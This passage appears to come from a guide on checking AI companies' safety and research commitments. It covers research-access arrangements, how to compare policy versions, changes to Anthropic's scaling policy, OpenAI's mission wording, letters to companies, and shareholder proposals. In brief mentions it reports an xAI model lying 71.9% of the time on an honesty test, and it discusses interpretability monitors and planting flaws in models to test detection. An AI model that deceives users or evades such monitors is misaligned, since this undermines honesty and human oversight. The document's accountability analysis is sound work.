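The pilot also excluded business customers and people who use Claude through other companies' software. An economist interested in job loss would particularly want to study the businesses. Each study used a separate sample, and the tool can't follow the same people over time, so it can't show whether someone became more dependent on Claude over several months.

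Meta had tried a larger collaboration during the 2020 US election. Its staff studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. In one experiment, they replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for about three months. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation.

| Question | Anthropic Insights, 2026 | Meta election studies, 2020 |
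|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Anthropic, for the runs | Meta, though the outside academics took no pay from it |
| Who set the scope? | The partners, within what the tool could answer | The academics and Meta's researchers together |
| Who saw the raw data? | No outside researcher | Meta's staff |
| Who could edit the report? | Anthropic could review it on four listed grounds | Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds |
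| Who had the last word? | Anthropic on the data, the partners on their conclusions | The outside lead authors on the papers |

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the Meta project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (Science, 2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't recommend the arrangement as a model for others. He argued that researchers aren't independent if their independence depends on the company's permission. The academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, so they could easily fail to ask for something important.

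A later dispute supported his concern. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to Science that the feed experiment had overlapped with emergency changes Meta made to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. They said the experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the algorithm designed to show less misinformation than usual. The academics had the final say over their paper, but Meta could change the algorithm during the experiment.

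### Is partial access better than none?

Supporters of these arrangements can point to results. Without outside assessors' access, OpenAI might still not be monitoring its training runs, and the public wouldn't know that METR considered Anthropic's risk report inadequate. The terms of access can also improve as assessors gain experience, and a company that has given access once will find it harder to argue that doing so is impossible.

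*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that partial access can do harm by making a company look supervised when it isn't. Gyges points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, which METR discloses, and to the free tokens, which are worth a lot of money. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

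Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two most critical autumn reviews of Anthropic. Those reviews and the one from May make it hard to believe that METR simply tells its friends what they want to hear. But his point about power still holds, because METR can't make Anthropic write a better report.

Partial access is probably worth having if the assessor discloses the terms and the company doesn't claim more than the assessor found. Meta didn't meet the second condition in 2023. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the election studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The experiments had changed people's feeds for about three months during one election, so they couldn't show the effects of using Facebook for years.

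## When a commitment is changed, dropped or left unreported

Companies revise their promises while outsiders are still checking them. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, between September 2023 and May 2025, and another five between February and July 2026. A company that never updated its policy on a fast-moving technology would probably be neglecting it, so revision isn't a bad sign in itself. Anyone checking a promise needs to know what changed, what reason the company gave, and how much of the original promise remains.

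### How to compare versions

1. **Save a dated copy.** Keep a PDF, and also submit the page to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, where other people can consult it. Governments move pages too. When Anthropic cited the 2023 White House commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it had to link to a copy in the National Archives.
2. **Compare the full texts.** A word processor can mark every difference. A company's own summary of the changes is only a starting point. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, had to clarify an article about a changed promise on Anthropic's fourth level of safeguards. Anthropic's version page didn't highlight the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it.
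3. **Find the stated reason.** It may be in a changelog, a blog post or an executive's reply on social media. Note who gave it and when.
4. **Classify the change.** The table has five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The company did what it promised, then updated the text | Anthropic launched the "moonshot" security research it had set as a goal |
| Replaced | A new promise covers the subject of the old one | Anthropic then set more detailed goals for those projects |
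| Narrowed | The promise remains but covers less | OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework |
| Withdrawn | The company no longer makes the promise | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone |
| Silent | The text changed, or the reports stopped, without a stated reason | OpenAI's mission lost the word "safely" in its tax form |

A company can also narrow or withdraw a promise without saying so, and then both labels apply. Or it can keep the wording but reinterpret it, as OpenAI did when it told senators that its Superalignment promise covered safety work across the company. It therefore helps to save later statements about a promise along with the promise itself.

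Anthropic makes comparing versions easier than most companies do. Its version page has a dated entry for each change and marked-up copies for several versions, though not for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite. Some entries are candid. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason is plausible, but a checker should record both the missed deadline and the extension, because the longer limit is easier to meet.

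Footnotes can also change or limit a commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic amended one so that its third level of security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Previously, that level had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but began using that level the same month. In a separate footnote on manipulation in the same version, Anthropic wrote that it was consulting experts on highly persuasive models but didn't yet understand this ability well enough to include it in its commitments.

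### Groups that track changes

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a website called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Of the trackers described here, Watchtower shows the clearest signs of recent upkeep, with several cases from February 2026. Gallagher summarises some of the site's cases for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, for example, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

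The wording of xAI's policy hadn't changed, so comparing versions would not have revealed the problem. Watchtower is useful for finding such cases, but the Midas Project, which runs it, campaigns for stricter rules and writes as a critic, so it is worth reading the company's reply and the original text before repeating one of its findings.

The person who runs AI Lab Watch announced a page of companies' commitments in May 2024 and planned to keep it up to date. A page like this depends on one person's free time, so a promise may be missing only because the page is out of date. The date of the newest entry helps readers judge this. An outdated page can still be good evidence of what companies were promising at the time. The same applies to the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker, which covers a single set of pledges. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to the companies' frameworks and has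 fields for the dates each was published and last updated, so it is a convenient place to start a comparison.

These trackers mostly cover safety frameworks and other promises about conduct, and none focuses on research into social risks. Someone interested in a promise to study job loss, for example, will probably have to keep their own copies of it.

### The White House commitments on Anthropic's site

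Anthropic's web page on voluntary commitments listed 72 promises from the previous 16 months when it opened in 2024, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that the page no longer included the 2023 White House commitments, among them the promises to share information about AI's risks and to research bias and discrimination. The page still listed a separate White House pledge on sexual images made with AI.

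When Anthropic removed its commitments on AI bias and discrimination from its website, the timing looked suspicious because President Trump had recently revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and his own order called for AI "free from ideological bias". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied to the Midas Project's posts that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that he also said Anthropic still followed the commitments.

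Later documents mostly support Clark. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its scaling policy that the policy helped satisfy the White House commitments, and by August the commitments were back in the list on its web page. But in July 2026 Anthropic still didn't tag any of the page's activities as work towards the 2023 commitments, and the only White House tag for reducing AI's harms was the one on sexual images. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also omits the earlier sentence about satisfying the White House commitments.

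Anthropic made a change without announcing it, then explained it and partly reversed it. There is no good evidence that it withdrew the promise to research bias, and it reports doing research on discriminatory outputs. Asking about the change quickly and in public was useful, because Clark answered in the same thread.

### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax form

For several years, OpenAI wrote in its nonprofit's tax returns that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money for investors. In the return it filed in November 2025, which covers 2024, OpenAI dropped "safely" and the phrase about money, and described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

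OpenAI didn't give a reason in the statement, so this was a silent change. It may mean less than it seems to, because the new wording closely matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The Charter's mission sentence also leaves out "safely", and the Charter deals with safety research separately. Someone at OpenAI may have copied this better-known version. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the missing phrase about money, because OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit company at the time and investors wanted a return.

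Deleting the word did not remove any research promise, though a critic can reasonably treat the edit as a sign of OpenAI's priorities. Someone checking OpenAI's research should put more weight on the Charter's promise to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and on whether the company still publishes that research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its scaling policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy used if-then rules. For instance, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place. Many readers understood this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't provide those protections, whatever its competitors did.

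Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse, separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, including stronger security. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

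- **Its tests didn't give clear answers.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
- **Governments had acted slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade them to require safeguards from everyone.
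- **One company might be unable to meet the highest standards.** The research organisation RAND describes its top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

These rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported the change in the context of a pressure campaign by the Pentagon. Anthropic didn't mention the campaign among its reasons, and we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

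*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the old promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

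Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. They also value the two documents introduced with the change, regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. But Anthropic sets those goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund would have liked it to commit to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, which would also have made its research easier to check.

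Critics are more concerned with what Anthropic let people believe about its old policy than with the new one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He cites a public exchange in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger rebuked someone for doubting the policy, writing that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic. Hubinger replies that he was describing the policy's lines, not promising that they would never move.

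Habryka also considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz still want the company to face consequences for breaking its promise. Their position is consistent, because if a company can break a promise without consequences, outsiders have no reason to rely on its next one. Gallagher concludes more broadly that rules companies write for themselves will drift towards the weakest. He notes that two researchers predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

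The escape clause is a partial defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but it required a competitor to act first. In version 3.4 Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem. The fairest label is "withdrawn, with reasons", because Risk Reports and public goals are a different kind of commitment from a promise to stop. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification didn't restore the promise.

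Anthropic reported in April that it had achieved the Roadmap's goal of launching its moonshot projects on security. That goal required no more than starting the projects, which took only weeks. The more detailed goals that replaced it are a better test of whether the research produces anything.

### A research goal for 2027

Anthropic has also changed a research plan. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The team has had more success translating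 a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The new plan doesn't necessarily abandon Amodei's goal of detecting problems, since a tool might detect most of them without anyone being able to explain the whole model. Concentrating on practical tools could even help Anthropic reach the goal. Whether it can still do so in time depends partly on what "by 2027" means. When the team described its tools as not yet reliable enough, the company had four weeks left if the deadline was the start of that year, or nearly 13 months if it was the end.

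"Most model problems" is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many problems remain undiscovered. Researchers can get some idea by training flaws into models and counting how many the tools find. Finding 16 of 20 planted flaws would be evidence of progress, though flaws that arise naturally may be harder to detect. Anthropic could make the goal checkable by choosing such a test before the deadline.

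Whether an openly explained change of research plan breaks a promise depends on what the company promised. Researchers should drop a method that isn't working, and a company that promised to study a problem can keep its word by trying another method. If it stops studying the problem, it breaks the promise even if it explains why. Missing a target for results is a failure, but it isn't dishonest unless the company knew from the start that it couldn't succeed.

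An explanation also doesn't make up for harm to people who relied on the original plan. This matters more for the promise to pause, which some people considered when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. But others can also rely on a research target. For example, another laboratory might neglect other safety methods because it expects interpretability to be ready in time. Early notice gives those relying on a plan a chance to adjust.

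Anthropic's change of plan looks much more like ordinary research management than a broken promise. The team announced it before the end of 2027, gave a reason and kept working on safety. A checker could record the team's aims as narrowed and the 2027 goal as undecided. The new 18-month period ends in June 2028, which is a good time to check what the work has produced.

### Asking the company

If a company has published nothing about a promise, the simplest next step is to write to the company. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, did this for the White House commitments and for an accord on deceptive AI in elections that companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. It wrote to signatories on 18 December 2024 and later published the correspondence.

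The Brennan Center's letter is a good model. It named each pledge, linked to the evidence the Center had already collected, and asked companies to answer commitment by commitment. It also told them when the Center would publish its assessment, so they knew the public might learn if they didn't reply. Its one small mistake was to give the deadline as "Monday, January 16", which was a Thursday, so the chip designer Arm had to write back to ask which day was correct.

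The replies varied a lot. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, replied the same day and pointed to an update on its election work. Arm sent one paragraph about technology for tracing the origin of digital content. Google replied a day late but went through the White House commitments by number, citing the $10 million AI Safety Fund under the first. Amazon (2025) replied 12 days late, after the Brennan Center sent a reminder. It organised its answer around its own eight "dimensions" of responsible AI, then described its red-teaming, security, industry memberships and watermarks.

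Amazon's answer mentions no studies of bias, job loss or any other societal risk, although the heading of the seventh White House commitment includes research on such risks. This doesn't prove that Amazon had done none, because a communications department may not know what the company's scientists have published. A narrower question would have been harder to avoid, such as "Since July 2023, which studies of bias or discrimination has Amazon published, and which has it started but not published?"

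Writing to a company again can also yield more information. When the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for an updated version of its Deep Think system in February 2026, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of an earlier model applied. After a follow-up question, Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations, according to Gallagher. From the second answer, outsiders learned of more tests that they could specifically request.

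A checker should keep the question with the reply and record whether the company answered it, answered a different question, declined or didn't respond. Failure to respond is weak evidence, since the message may have gone to the wrong person. It is stronger evidence if the company confirmed receipt and had several weeks to answer.

Legislators can get answers from companies that ignore other people. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories of the Munich accord in May 2024, and the Brennan Center used their written responses as evidence, though it found none from Gen, a cybersecurity company. A letter from a single senator is only a request, so companies can answer it vaguely or not at all, whereas a regulator's subpoena is legally binding. But the senator's office can publish the replies, and executives may have to explain a misleading one at a hearing.

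### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in a listed American company can ask for a report by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. SEC rules require them to have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Someone who first bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 therefore can't file a proposal there until November 2027. The vote is normally advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority, though directors who do so may lose support at the next election.

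Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, used this method to ask Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for reports on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation, and on how well the companies were dealing with it. This is close to asking for research on a social risk, because a company can't judge how well its measures work without studying them. Other investors asked Amazon to create a board committee on AI, and Microsoft to report on the risks of how it obtains AI training data.

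| Company and meeting | Request | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | 36% |

All the boards recommended voting against these proposals. They usually argued that the company already had policies, oversight and public reports on the subject, so another report would add little. A checker can test that argument by looking in the existing reports for the information the shareholders requested. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the first vote in the table. The vote did not prompt the report, because Microsoft had promised it in 2023,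 before the vote.

The percentages for Alphabet and Meta understate support among ordinary investors because both companies have two classes of voting shares, and their founders hold shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% at Meta. If Zuckerberg voted against the misinformation proposal and every share was voted, the 17% in favour came from the other 39% of votes, so about 44% of the votes he didn't control supported it. The same calculation for Alphabet gives about 37%. The true figures are probably higher, because many small investors don't vote.

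Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share, so their results don't need this correction. After the correction, outside investors at Meta were about twice as likely to support a report on misinformation as Microsoft's shareholders had been a few months earlier. But no proposal can pass at Meta without Zuckerberg's support. At Alphabet, Brin and Page can together defeat a proposal for a report on the questions Brin raised in his letter.

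Companies must publish the results of shareholder votes on Form 8-K within four business days of the meeting. They don't have to put every proposal to a vote. The SEC's staff used to rule on most disputes about whether a company could exclude one, but announced in November 2025 that it would mostly stop doing so for the following proxy season. That makes it easier for companies to exclude proposals, so a lack of votes on AI in 2026 wouldn't show that shareholders had lost interest. An investor can still publish an excluded proposal and the company's reasons for excluding it, which gives anyone checking the company's original promise another dated statement to compare it with.
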